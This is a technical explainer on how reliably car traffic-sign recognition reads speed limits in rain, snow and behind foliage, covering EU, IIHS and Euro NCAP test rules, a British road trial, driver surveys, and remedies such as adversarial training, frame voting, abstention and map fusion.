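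With such pairs, the engineers can check whether the simulation predicts which signs fail. In an invented example, a classifier misreads 24 of 200 signs in real rain and 12 of the same 200 in drawn rain, with 9 signs misread in both. The drawn rain correctly predicts 9 of the 24 real failures and gives 3 false alarms. Making it heavier until it also causes 24 errors would match the error rate, but if only 12 of those signs also failed in real rain, the simulation would still miss half of the real failures.

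The engineers should therefore adjust the simulation on half of the signs and check it on the other half, preferably with a second classifier as well. If the match holds, they have some reason to trust the simulation for combinations they can't film often enough, such as heavy rain on an overgrown sign at night.

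## What do approval tests and road trials show about real-world reliability?

Approval tests and road trials use complete cars instead of cropped pictures of signs, so the results depend on the windscreen, the detector, the map and the display as well as the classifier. Official tests exclude most situations such as rain or a sign beside an overgrown hedge, and published trial results seldom separate these from other causes of error. They therefore give little evidence of how often drivers see a wrong speed limit in such conditions.

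### The European approval test

New cars in the European Union have needed intelligent speed assistance (ISA) since July 2024. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the test that each type of car must pass. Its preamble lists bad weather and damaged signs among the things that can make the speed limit unclear. It calls ISA a "best-effort driver assistance system" and leaves the driver responsible for obeying the limit.

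The first part of the test checks whether the car can read signs that aren't in its map, such as temporary ones at roadworks. The testing body selects at least three different speed limit signs, including an electronic one. The car drives past each sign and must display the right limit no later than two seconds after passing it, which at 72 km/h is 40 m beyond the sign. The requirement applies under these conditions:

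| Factor | Condition |
|---|---|
| Cover | No foliage, snow or dirt over any part of the sign |
| Damage | No significant fading, bending, vandalism or loss of reflectivity |
| View | Clear for at least one continuous second |
| Weather | None that affects the visibility of signs, such as fog, heavy rain or snow |
| Light | Day or night, but no direct blinding sunlight |

A car travelling at 72 km/h covers 20 m in one second. In that time, Edge-TSR, the research system described earlier, would run its detector about five times, just enough to produce the five readings it votes on. If a hedge leaves the sign in view for less than a second, the requirement doesn't apply.

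A manufacturer can choose to run the sign test in other conditions if the testing body agrees. Reading three signs out of three is weak evidence by itself. By the earlier rule for faultless tests, a system that missed 63% of such signs would still pass about one time in 20. The manufacturer must therefore also supply documents showing that the system recognises the other signs in the regulation's catalogue.

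The second part is a drive of 400 km on public roads, which may end after 300 km if the score has settled. It measures distance-based accuracy, the share of the distance driven during which the car shows the right speed limit:

$$A_{\text{distance}} = \frac{d_{\text{correct}}}{d_{\text{total}}}$$

To pass, the car must show the correct speed limit for at least 90% of the total distance and at least 80% of the distance on each of three kinds of road: urban roads, non-urban roads, and motorways or similar. It may use its map as well as its camera. At least 15% of the distance must be in darkness, but there is no separate pass mark for darkness. A car that drives 60 of the 400 km in the dark and shows the wrong limit for half of that distance, spread over the three kinds of road, still scores 92.5% and passes if it makes no other mistakes.

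The drive doesn't have to include any rain. The accuracy requirement doesn't cover fog, heavy rain or snow, although light rain seems to be allowed. A pass is therefore evidence of how a car performs in fair weather, mostly by day.

These exclusions have a reasonable purpose. Testers can't reproduce the same rain for two cars tested in different months, and a manufacturer shouldn't fail because a hedge has grown over a sign. The European Commission also believes that a car shouldn't have to interpret speed limits better than an average driver. But the regulation also excludes signs with a few leaves across them, many of which an average driver can read.

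### How the official score treats hidden signs

On the 400 km drive, a sign doesn't count if leaves or a parked vehicle partly obstruct it. The regulation sets no minimum for how much of the sign they must cover. The testers remove the stretch of road that the sign governs from both the correct distance and the total distance. If the car showed the right limit there anyway, perhaps because the map supplied it, the manufacturer can ask for that stretch to count, which the regulation allows case by case.

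In an invented example, two cars drive the same 400 km, and partly hidden signs govern 20 km of it:

| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the other 380 km | 345 km | 341 km |
| Correct on the 20 km governed by hidden signs | 0 km | 20 km |
| Score without the hidden signs | 90.8% | 89.7% |
| Score with the hidden signs | 86.3% | 90.3% |

Both cars can pass, car A with the hidden signs left out and car B with them counted. A buyer who knows only that both passed can't tell that one of them showed the wrong limit after every hidden sign.

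The option rewards manufacturers for adding a good map, which the regulation describes as part of the most reliable kind of system. But it also means that the official score can only overstate a car's accuracy on hidden signs. How much it does so depends on the number of overgrown signs on the route. The manufacturer and the testers agree on the route in advance, and must choose it so that the result depends on the car's performance.

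The manufacturer must maintain the required accuracy for at least 14 years after making the car. Map updates must come at least once a year, free for the first seven years. A windscreen collects scratches and chips over that time, and a test of a new car can't show how well the camera will work through them.

### When something blocks the camera or the limit is unclear

The regulation requires a warning light when the car detects that something is blocking a sensor, such as mud on the glass in front of the camera. It exempts temporary obstructions such as sun glare. It doesn't specify how much dirt should trigger the warning, and its test procedures don't include a drive with a dirty camera. Software can detect a thick splash of mud fairly easily, because part of the picture stops changing. A thin film of salt only lowers the contrast, as mist would, and may never trigger the light.

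A different signal applies when the system can't determine the speed limit because a sign is partly obstructed, missing or ambiguous. The car may display an assumed limit, but must put a prominent question mark next to it. An 80 sign with a leaf over the left side of the 8 would be one such case.

The question mark appears only if the software detects that the limit is uncertain. The classifier in the earlier example assigned 95% confidence to 30 when the sign showed 80, so the car would have displayed 30 without a question mark. If a hedge hides the whole sign, the detector finds nothing, and a car without the sign in its map has no information to suggest that the previous limit no longer applies.

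Manufacturers must also report how people use ISA, including how much of the time or distance drivers have it switched on and how often they override the limit it shows. From July 2024, approval authorities had to pass combined figures to the Commission at least every six months for two years. These figures can reveal whether drivers tolerate the system, but they don't measure its error rate, since a driver may override a displayed limit either because it is wrong or to go faster.

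### Tests for consumer ratings

In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is preparing its own rating. IIHS's *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026), a draft from June, excludes even more conditions than the European approval test. The car drives on a closed, straight and flat track with a clean, undamaged windscreen. The protocol doesn't allow testing in rain, snow, hail, fog, smoke or ash. Tests require daylight brighter than 2,000 lux, and if the car is heading towards the sun, the sun must be at least 15 degrees above the horizon.

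The signs are at least 61 cm wide, about the size of the sign in the earlier examples, and stand in standard positions. In the reading test, the car passes a sign with a higher limit and then one with a lower limit, and the testers repeat the drive three times. The other tests check whether ISA switches itself on each time the car starts and how it warns a speeding driver. Easy signs make sense for testing the warning, because testers can't judge it if the car misses the sign. IIHS will set the rating scale after a first round of tests, but whatever scale it chooses, a good rating will be weak evidence of how well a car reads signs in a storm.

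Euro NCAP, which awards safety stars to new cars in Europe, has lengthened its road test. The old one covered 60 miles (about 97 km), according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) requires at least 2,000 km on public roads in three to five countries, with at least a tenth of the distance at night. Euro NCAP chooses the route. The rules for these drives set no weather conditions, so a car may encounter rain, fog or snow.

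This makes the drives more realistic but harder to compare. One car might cover its 2,000 km in a dry June and another in a wet November. If the second scores lower, the cause could be its software or the season. Even 2,000 km is too short to measure the effect of a rare condition. If a car passes 1,000 speed limit changes and 5% are in heavy rain, an accuracy of 80% on those 50 cases has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. At least 60% of the distance in each country must be on highways and no more than 10% in towns, so the drives provide little evidence about reliability in built-up areas.

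The protocol adds event-based accuracy, the share of speed limit changes that the car displays correctly within two seconds before or after the real change. False changes on the display also count as events, so the score falls when a car changes the displayed limit after reading a sticker on a truck. For example, a car that displays 90 of 100 real changes correctly but adds ten false ones would score 90 out of 110, or 82%.

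Of the 40 points for driver assistance, a car earns two for distance-based accuracy above 80% and two for event-based accuracy. The threshold for events is unclear because the current protocol gives it as "> 80 -10%", which may mean 70%, without explaining the notation. An earlier draft, Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance* (2024), set it at 80%.

Weather can also change the speed limit, because some signs set a lower one for wet or icy roads. The EU regulation lets a car ignore the weather and show the limit for the most common conditions, so a car can read every sign correctly in the rain, pass the approval test and still display a limit that is too high. Under the Euro NCAP protocol, a car must either show the limit that applies, for instance in rain, or indicate that a conditional limit exists. Showing the right limit for wet roads earns 0.4 points.

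### Two scores for the same drive

Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, compared the two measures in a trial published in June 2026. Its staff drove three cars a little over 4,500 miles in just over three weeks, according to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) also reports the results for the best and worst car.

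| Car | Distance-based accuracy | Event-based accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |

All three cars exceeded the EU's 90% threshold for distance, but the MG showed the wrong speed limit at about one in four limit changes and the BMW at one in ten. The testers ignored delays of up to two seconds, so slow displays don't explain these errors.

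The two scores can differ widely. For example, if the speed limit changes 20 times over a 100 km drive, a car might get five changes wrong and show the wrong limit for 1 km each time before another sign or the map corrects it. Its distance-based accuracy is 95%, because it showed the wrong limit for 5 of the 100 km, but its event-based accuracy is 75%, because it got 5 of the 20 changes wrong.

More generally, let *g* be the average distance between changes and *w* the average distance for which a wrong limit stays on the display. If every wrong stretch begins at a change that the car got wrong, then

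$$1 - A_{\text{distance}} = (1 - A_{\text{event}})\,\frac{w}{g}$$

The MG showed the wrong limit for 8.7% of the distance and got 25.7% of the limit changes wrong, so its errors lasted, on average, about a third of the distance between changes. The fraction was about a sixth for the BMW and an eighth for the Tesla. If the limit changed every 3 miles, the MG would have shown each wrong limit for about a mile, the BMW for half a mile and the Tesla for a little over a third of a mile. The Tesla made more errors than the BMW but seems to have corrected them sooner, unless its errors were on shorter stretches of road.

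Distance-based accuracy is especially forgiving when an overgrown sign marks the start of a new limit. In Britain, a smaller repeater sign may stand as far as 450 m after the first sign, according to *Blooming spring!*, a survey report by the British motoring organisation RAC. Suppose a car misses the first sign at all 20 changes in the example but reads a repeater 450 m later each time. Its event-based accuracy is zero, but it is wrong for only 9 km out of 100, so its distance-based accuracy is 91%, enough to meet the EU's overall threshold. The regulation tells testers to check that the limit changes at a "reasonable distance" from the right place, but gives no figure.

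Sign recognition matters most to a driver where the speed limit changes, particularly at the edge of a village, where a late reading means entering at the old speed. Yousif Al-Ani, Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance, told Auto Express that the minimum should probably be 90% of events, which only the BMW would meet. The threshold in the Euro NCAP protocol is unclear, and this matters in practice because the MG would pass at 70% but fail at 80%.

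Euro NCAP's earlier rating didn't separate the best car in Thatcham's trial from the worst. Autocar reports that Euro NCAP rated speed assistance "adequate" in both the MG ZS and the BMW 5 Series, which it grouped with the i5. The 16-point gap in Thatcham's trial is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if each car had encountered only 100 speed-limit changes, equally good cars would rarely differ by that much, provided they drove similar roads.

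Neither measure reflects the size of an error. Al-Ani said that when the Tesla displayed the wrong limit, it was usually off by 10 mph, while the BMW was much further off. All three cars also displayed limits that don't exist on British public roads, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. Some of the low ones may have been correct readings of signs on private land, such as car parks. Awan reports Thatcham's warning that such readings can make a car brake or accelerate harshly if its cruise control follows the displayed limit.

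The trial doesn't show how many of the errors were due to weather or foliage. Al-Ani attributed the Tesla's errors to weak map data in the countryside and trouble with LED signs, neither of which involves rain or leaves. A car could also miss a change because a sign is in an odd position or applies to another lane, or because a limit starts without a numbered sign. Good classifiers misread about 1% of clear, cropped signs, but even the BMW was wrong at 10% of changes, so most of its errors probably weren't misreadings of clear signs, and bad visibility is only one other possible cause.

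### Passing the same signs again and again

Researchers need many passes of the same signs to separate the effect of location from that of weather. In an invented example, a fleet of cars passes 100 signs 50 times each. The cars detect 80 of the signs on every pass and the other 20 on half of the passes. Their average detection rate is 90%, but all the misses are at the same 20 signs. If the cars also did equally well with the windscreen wipers on and off, this would suggest that a sign's location matters more than the weather.

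That conclusion depends on how the researchers listed the signs. If they built the list from the cars' own detections, it leaves out any sign that no car detected, such as one deep inside a hedge, which would be the worst case for a camera. If the cars had also passed ten undetected signs, the true average would be 82%. An independent list, for example from someone walking the route, would fix this.

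Wiper use is also a crude measure of weather. Drivers turn wipers on in drizzle, in spray from other vehicles and to clean the glass. In the Qualcomm recordings, heavy rain made up 4% of the rainy sequences. If the fleet met a similar mix, few of the passes with wipers on would be in heavy rain, and the average could hide a large effect of heavy rain. Wiper use also doesn't indicate fog, low sun or dew on the sign.

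Location and weather aren't fully separate causes either. Suppose a tree's leaves hide a sign in summer, so that cars detect it on every winter pass but on only 40% of summer passes. With equal numbers of each, the location's average is 70%, and an analyst who compares locations would blame the place, although the sign is readable for half the year. A sign that faces the low sun every morning would cause the same confusion. Comparing each location's results between summer and winter, or between wet and dry weather, would separate these effects, as in the paired experiments described earlier.

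A detection rate of this kind measures something different from Thatcham's event-based accuracy. A car can detect a sign but show the wrong limit because the sign applies to another lane, or miss a sign but show the right limit from its map.

### How often do leaves hide signs?

The overall error rate depends heavily on the share of signs that are covered, as the earlier calculation with invented shares showed. The best-known British figures come from surveys of drivers. *Overgrown gardens are blocking road signs, RAC warn* (Eichler, 2026) reports a poll of 1,412 motorists for the RAC, in which 94% had seen signs behind branches, trees or hedges, and over half saw them frequently. Because of overgrown foliage, 19% had accidentally broken the speed limit, 21% had missed a turn, 13% had braked sharply and 5% had missed a give way sign.

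In the earlier RAC survey, 74% of drivers said speed limit signs were the type most likely to be overgrown, and 52% named the 30 mph sign in particular. Rural roads were the worst affected according to 48% of drivers, while only 9% said urban roads were. Nearly all drivers (92%) realised that foliage had obscured a sign only as they passed it, and 18% realised only when they saw a repeater sign.

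These surveys show that the problem is widespread, but they count drivers rather than signs, and thousands of people can report the same overgrown sign on a busy road. "Frequently" is also vague. A driver who passes 50 signs a day would meet a hidden one about every three weeks if leaves covered one sign in 1,000, and two or three a day if they covered one in 20. The driver would report having seen hidden signs in either case, and might well say "frequently" in both, although the two rates differ by a factor of 50.

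Drivers also can't report a sign they never noticed. The 30 mph sign may get the most mentions because it is among the most common signs, or because missing it can lead to a fine, so it could be no more likely to be overgrown than a sign for a bend.

The two surveys also differ on how many drivers have broken the speed limit because of obscured signs, which should be fairly stable. In the earlier survey, 42% of those who had noticed obscured signs had done so. Since 92% had noticed such signs, that is about 39% of all drivers, twice the 19% in the 2026 poll. The share who had noticed obscured signs was nearly the same, at 92% in the earlier survey and 94% in 2026. The gap could come from differences in the question's wording or the time period it covered, which is more likely than a sudden improvement in how Britain's hedges are maintained.

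Neither survey measured how much of each sign the leaves covered, though a camera's chance of reading a sign depends on this. An RAC spokesperson said that in-car sign readers are redundant if a sign isn't visible. That is true of systems that rely only on a camera, but many cars also have a map.

Detection records from cars could provide a much better estimate of how many signs leaves hide. If a fleet detects a sign on every pass in January but on few passes in July, leaves are probably covering it in July. Researchers could combine these records with an independent list of signs to estimate the share hidden each month on each kind of road.

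### Crashes and other incidents

No public crash investigation appears to have concluded that an automated car missed a sign because leaves or snow hid it. This is only weak evidence that such cases are rare, because the driver remains responsible when using ISA, and the police would normally record a crash at too high a speed as speeding. To trace such a crash to a missed sign, an investigator would have to ask what the display showed and then find out why.

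Data on a missed sign may no longer exist by the time someone investigates. To protect drivers' privacy, the EU regulation forbids intelligent speed assistance from continuously recording, keeping or sending data about specific cases of speeding, except where the function itself or another EU law on vehicle approval requires it. Separate crash recorders fall under other laws, but most missed signs don't lead to a crash. If a driver enters a village at 60 mph because a hedge hides the 30 sign and the display still shows 60, the driver may get a fine, but nobody will count it as a failure of sign recognition.

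## What makes recognition more reliable when a sign is hard to see?

Several remedies could help a car that misses a 30 speed limit sign behind a hedge. Its maker could train the classifier on covered signs, combine readings from several frames, or leave the display blank when the software's confidence is low. A map could supply the limit, or the council could cut the hedge. Each remedy addresses only some causes of failure.

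### Training on rain and snow

The simplest form of data augmentation alters training pictures at random, for example by drawing rain on them. Adversarial training instead searches for the most damaging alteration and trains the network on that:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{z \in Z} L\big(f_\theta(G(x,z)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

*x* is a clear picture of a sign, *y* is the sign's correct type, and *G* is a second network that adds weather to the picture. The numbers in *z* control the weather's appearance, within limits *Z*. *L* measures how wrong the classifier *f* is. The inner part finds the weather that causes the largest error on each picture, and the outer part adjusts the classifier's weights θ to reduce the average of those errors.

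*From Snow to Rain*, published by MIT Lincoln Laboratory in January 2026, compares these methods on CURE-TSR. All the classifiers were small networks with the same design. The table gives their accuracy at severity level 5, which was also the level of the generated weather.

| Training pictures | Snow | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Clear only | under 70% | 57.9% |
| Clear, plus harmful pixel noise | under 70% | 54.0% |
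| Clear, plus mixtures of ordinary image edits (AugMix) | about 55% | 29.7% |
| Clear, plus random generated weather | 76.1% | 59.2% |
| Clear, plus worst-case generated weather | 75.8% | 62.8% |

Training on milder weather worked better for rain, perhaps because level 5 rain leaves too little of the sign for a network to learn from. Networks trained on level 2 rain reached 66.1% with random weather and 70.2% with the worst case, even though the test rain was at level 5. For snow, harsher training was better by two or three points.

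Searching for the worst weather takes ten steps per picture, which makes training much slower. The paper recommends random weather as a faster alternative. In the paper's own test, this caused no statistically significant loss in snow but a significant loss of 4.1 points in the heaviest rain, although the paper describes the alternative as having no significant loss.

The gains did not carry over well from one kind of alteration to another. Training with pixel noise or AugMix, neither of which includes weather, left the network worse in heavy rain than training on clear pictures alone. The study doesn't report whether training on snow helps in rain. Its generated weather imitated the effects used in the test, so the gains would probably be smaller for a car in real rain.

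### Training with part of the sign covered

*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) is about protecting classifiers from malicious stickers, but its results also apply to branches that cover signs. The researchers placed black squares, each covering about 8% of the picture, at 36 positions on German signs. A small network misread about 3% of signs when the squares were near the border, and 50 to 59% when they were at the four central positions.

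A picture passed the next test only if the network could read it under each square alone and each pair of squares, 666 combinations in all. With ResNet-50, a larger network, only 4.8% of pictures passed after normal training. Training on pictures with two squares, often over the centre, raised this to 60.0%.

Training on covered pictures reduced accuracy on uncovered signs from 99.2% to 97.9%, so errors more than doubled. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a similar drop in accuracy from adversarial training in general. Saxena and colleagues covered every training picture. Leaving some uncovered might have made the drop smaller, but they didn't test this.

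Covering the important parts of training images seems to help in other tasks too. *CA-Cut* (2025) trained a robot to navigate between rows of crops under a canopy of leaves. Masks placed over the rows reduced its average error by 20.8% compared with randomly placed masks. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), training with random black rectangles also helped, raising accuracy by almost 10% on house numbers covered by the same kind of rectangles.

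Black squares imitate leaves poorly, though, because they add no misleading detail. When Saxena and colleagues put harmful patterned patches on the signs, the training alone raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.6% to 80.7% but lowered the small network's from 76.1% to 70.0%. Gimaletdinova and colleagues got their best results with real photographs of covered signs, which avoid this problem.

Speed limit signs are the hardest case. Before the special training, none of the 651 speed limit pictures passed the test of 666 combinations, because some of the squares hide the digits. The paper gives no separate result for these pictures after the training. They made up a third of the test pictures, so all of them could be among the 40% that still failed. If the cover hides the whole number, training a network to answer "80" anyway teaches it to guess, perhaps from the background, so it would be better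 to train it to label the sign unreadable.

### Combining several frames

Suppose a classifier misreads 30% of frames, and the car accepts whatever most of the last five readings say. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least three of the five are wrong is

$$10(0.3)^3(0.7)^2 + 5(0.3)^4(0.7) + (0.3)^5 \approx 16\%$$

Voting can't correct errors that repeat in every frame, such as those caused by a leaf stuck to the sign. Most roads would have both these errors and ones that vary from frame to frame. If leaves make 20% of signs unreadable and the classifier misreads the others in 12.5% of frames, the single-frame error rate is again 30%. Voting reduces it to 21%, with nearly all the remaining errors caused by leaves. Voting can also increase the error rate. If each frame has a 60% chance of being misread, the majority of five independent readings will be wrong 68% of the time.

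*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, a Fraunhofer study, tested voting across successive frames on German signs with artificially added rain, dirt and other defects. The classifier misread 7.89% of single frames. Voting reduced the error rate to 5.57% on average over the first ten frames, and to 3.69% by the tenth. If errors at the single-frame rate were independent, a vote over ten frames would fail less than 0.1% of the time. The improvement was smaller because most of the defects stayed the same as the vehicle approached each sign, so the classifier tended to repeat its mistakes.

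Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Against Camera Failures*, tested a more flexible way of combining frames. They simulated 13 camera faults in 103 settings on German, Italian and Belgian signs. Three networks classified each frame, alone or together. Another trained model combined the networks' confidences across each group of three frames, called a sliding window.

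On unaltered pictures, the best single networks scored 99.35% on the German signs, 99.72% on the Belgian and 96.03% on the Italian, while sliding windows scored 100% on all three collections. Sliding windows also scored 100% on the German signs when the pictures had blur, colour fringes, condensation, dead pixels, dirt or a missing step in the camera's colour processing. Colour fringes were the only fault for which they scored 100% on all three collections.

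Using windows of several frames helped little with a broken lens, ice, noise or extreme brightness. With a broken lens, this method did worse on the Italian signs than combining the outputs of several networks on a single frame.

These scores probably overstate how well windows would prevent misread speed limits, because the researchers merged all the sign types into at most nine broad groups, and confusing a 30 with an 80 might therefore not count as an error. The Belgian windows consisted of simultaneous pictures from three cameras, so their scores are better evidence about adding cameras than about waiting for another frame.

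The choice of network also mattered. AlexNet, the oldest of the three, performed best under several of the worst faults. The researchers used software to mark the areas of a picture that influenced a network's answer. It showed that AlexNet used features spread over the sign, while InceptionV3 relied on a few close together, which a single scratch could cover.

### When the car's movement opens a view

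If a system reads a sign in several video frames and chooses the most common result, it may misread a sign that is hidden for part of the approach. For example, a branch might cover the number until the car is close, so that three early misreadings outnumber two clear later readings. Giving more weight to frames where the sign appears larger would help, unless motion blur spoils them.

Mishra and colleagues' Edge-TSR has the same problem because it locks a label once enough readings agree. To replace a locked label, a new one needs at least three of the last five readings and an average confidence higher by a set margin. For example, if the old label has a confidence of 95% and the margin is 10 points, no new label can qualify while the old readings remain in the comparison. At 72 km/h, a vehicle travels about 20 m before all five readings are replaced.

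Locking a sign's label improved recognition when combined with voting across frames. On video of dense city traffic, Edge-TSR named 64.75% of signs correctly without using earlier frames. Voting alone raised this to 65.17%, and locking on confidence alone lowered it to 62.64%, but the two together reached 75.33%. Voting filtered out brief errors before the software locked a label, and locking stopped later errors from changing it.

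Edge-TSR's tracking, voting and filtering rules did not help every system. Adding them to another detector, YOLO-TS, lowered its accuracy from 72.90% to 66.98%. One reason was that a rule meant to ignore small advertisements changed the labels of 13.4% of the detector's boxes to "unknown".

The software must match readings to the same sign before it can combine them, which is difficult if a truck briefly hides the sign. Many trackers assume that an object keeps moving across the picture at a steady speed. With the earlier example camera, a sign 3 m to the side is 240 pixels from the centre when it is 25 m away, and is moving outwards at 192 pixels a second. If a truck hides it for half a second, a steady-speed tracker predicts that it will reappear 336 pixels from the centre, but it reappears at 400, almost a sign's width from the prediction.

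Lazar and colleagues built a tracker that also estimates the sign's acceleration. On their difficult scenes, single-frame detection found 73% of signs. Two standard trackers lowered this to 68% and 69%, while the new tracker raised it to 74%. The share of detections that were correct also rose, from 66% to 71%. The improvement over single frames is useful but modest, since no tracker can recover a number that the camera never captured.

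### Leaving the display blank

A classifier can also withhold an answer when its confidence is too low. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) describes coverage, the share of cases in which a model answers, and risk, the error rate among those answers. Raising the required confidence usually lowers both coverage and risk.

The best threshold depends on how much worse a wrong reading is than a blank display. This principle is known as Chow's rule. If *p* is the chance that a reading is right, the car should show it only when

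$$p > 1 - \frac{\text{cost of a blank display}}{\text{cost of a wrong reading}}$$

If showing a wrong speed limit is ten times as bad as showing none, the threshold is 90%. If it is five times as bad, the threshold is 80%. The invented results in the table below, for 1,000 signs in bad conditions, show the trade-off between blank displays and wrong readings. The last two columns count each blank display as 1 and each wrong reading as 10 or 5.

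| Show the reading if confidence is above | Blank | Wrong | Error rate when shown | Total cost, wrong = 10 | Total cost, wrong = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 85 | 8.5% | 850 | 425 |
| 60% | 50 | 55 | 5.8% | 600 | 325 |
| 80% | 150 | 25 | 2.9% | 400 | 275 |
| 95% | 300 | 7 | 1.0% | 370 | 335 |

The strictest threshold prevents 78 wrong readings but also withholds 222 correct ones. This is worthwhile only if a wrong reading is much worse than no reading. The same trade-off applies to real classifiers. According to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), a network in a 2017 experiment on photographs of everyday objects reduced its error rate to 2% by answering only 60% of the time. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's top five.

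Withholding an answer does less harm if the car soon passes another sign with the same limit. The system in *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* missed 18 of 39 signs, but in nine of its ten test drives it still read a limit at the first or second sign. If a system misses a single sign at the edge of a village, it cannot read the limit until the next repeater sign.

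### Confidence that falls too slowly

A confidence threshold works only if confidence is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the readings made with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. *From Snow to Rain* reports a calibration error of more than 30 points in the heaviest rain for the network trained only on clear pictures. That network was right 57.9% of the time, so if it was consistently overconfident, its average confidence was at least 88%. Worst-case training at level 5 reduced the error to 20.6 points, but by the same calculation, average confidence was still about 83% when accuracy was 62.8%. Many of the network's errors would therefore pass an 80% threshold.

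Fraunhofer's uncertainty wrapper estimates a classifier's error rate from the conditions, without changing the classifier. A decision tree sorts pictures into groups, such as dark pictures with heavy rain, and the researchers count the errors in each group to calculate an upper limit on the true error rate. For a group without errors, the earlier rule gives a limit of about 3 divided by the number of pictures at the 95% confidence level. The wrapper uses 99.9%, which raises the 3 to about 6.9. The lowest possible limit for a group of 200 pictures is therefore 3.4%, and a limit of 0.72% requires about 960 pictures without an error.

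The newer version, described in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers*, also uses information from earlier frames: how many readings agree with the current vote, how many different answers have come up, and how certain the earlier readings were. It doesn't simply multiply the uncertainties of separate readings, because the same dirt can cause errors in several of them.

This version guaranteed an error rate of no more than 0.72% for 65.9% of readings. That group is almost twice as large as the earlier version's best group and has less than half the uncertainty. A carmaker could show those readings normally and mark the rest as doubtful.

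The 99.9% guarantee is less certain than it sounds. The calibration pictures came from only 392 approaches to signs, each copied 28 times with different weather and reduced to ten frames. The method seems to count frames as separate cases, although the researchers found that errors tend to repeat within an approach. The result also depends on measuring conditions such as rain and dirt correctly, which is harder in a car than in a test where the researchers added them to the pictures.

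The nine defects don't include branches, either. If a leaf partly covered an 8 on a sunny day, the picture would fall in a group with good conditions, and the wrapper could give a wrong reading a low uncertainty. The "unreadable" label in the system of Lazar and colleagues is a more direct remedy because a model assigns it based on the image of the sign itself. The label should catch a sign covered in ivy, but a sign may still look readable when a small leaf turns an 8 into a 3.

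### When the map disagrees with the sign

A map can supply the speed limit when a camera can't read the sign, but the map may be out of date. *Traffic-Aware Navigation in Road Networks* (2026) filled gaps in its map by assuming a limit of 50 km/h on residential roads, while the city of Kingston was reducing most neighbourhood limits to 40 km/h. A car with such a map would show the wrong limit on many streets unless its camera could correct the error.

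Suppose the map says 50, but the camera sees what looks like a 40 with a leaf over part of the first digit. If these are the only two possibilities, the software can combine the evidence by multiplying the odds:

$$\frac{P(40)}{P(50)}\bigg|_{\text{map and camera}} = \frac{P(40)}{P(50)}\bigg|_{\text{map}} \times \frac{P(\text{picture} \mid 40)}{P(\text{picture} \mid 50)}$$

The last fraction says how many times more likely the picture is if the sign says 40.

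| Chance that the map is right | Camera's evidence for 40 | Chance that the limit is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 to 1 (half-hidden sign) | 34% |
| 95% | 1,000 to 1 (clear sign) | 98% |
| 50%, after local changes | 10 to 1 (half-hidden sign) | 91% |

A fixed rule such as "trust the camera" or "trust the map" gets at least one of these cases wrong. The software needs to account for the map's age and how clearly the camera saw the sign. The classifier's confidence also needs to match its accuracy, because unjustified odds of 1,000 to 1 for a half-hidden sign will override a correct map.

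Cars can help keep the map current by reporting the signs they see. *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (2026) describes earlier methods that combine observations from several journeys to find new or changed signs, and warns that false and missed signs strongly affect a map's reliability. More cars help if their errors differ. But if 20 cars pass the same overgrown sign in July and all miss it, an update could delete the sign from the map when drivers most need it there. Keeping a sign on the map until cars have also missed it in winter would prevent this.

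A laser scanner can also help to find a sign, even in the dark, because the sign's reflective surface returns a strong signal. But Lazar and colleagues report only a handful of laser points on a sign more than 100 m away, far too few to read a number. A dense branch blocks the laser too.

### Clearing the line of sight

Making signs easier to see would reduce the need for all these remedies. According to the RAC, Britain's official Traffic Signs Manual sets minimum clear visibility distances for repeater signs. A camera needs such a distance as much as a driver does. Mishra and colleagues calculate that at 71 km/h, a sign in view for two to three seconds, or about 40 to 60 m, gives Edge-TSR enough readings to settle on a label. With shorter views, it sometimes failed to settle on one in time.

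Cutting only the branches that touch a sign may not clear the camera's view of it. Suppose a sign stands 3 m to the side of the camera's path, and a tall hedge beside the road comes within 2 m of that path. From 60 m away, the line of sight enters the hedge 20 m before the sign, so the council would have to cut back all 20 m. For a view from 25 m, cutting back about 8 m would be enough. Moving the sign to the front of the hedge, if there is room, would solve the problem without repeated trimming.

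Councils first have to know which signs need attention. Drivers in Britain can report overgrown signs on an online map, and the RAC has asked councils to inspect all their signs, while acknowledging their tight budgets. In the RAC's 2023 survey, 38% of drivers said they relied on local knowledge when they couldn't see a sign they knew was there. Those drivers could report the hidden signs, although they need them least.

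Automatic inspection could find some of these signs before anyone reports them. *AI Driven Road Maintenance Inspection* (2021) proposed comparing pictures of Dutch signs with pictures of undamaged signs of the same type, and measuring the angle of the pole to find crooked signs. The method was meant to find damage, but a sign half covered by leaves would also differ from a picture of an undamaged one.

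In *A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment*, Zhang, Owor and colleagues (2025) used some training pictures with branches drawn over the edges of the sign or dense foliage over much of it. They recorded signs in Columbia, Missouri, with a camera and with a laser scanner that measured how well each sign reflected light. A vision-language model then described each sign's legibility, colour, shape and surroundings in a few words, and software converted these descriptions into scores.

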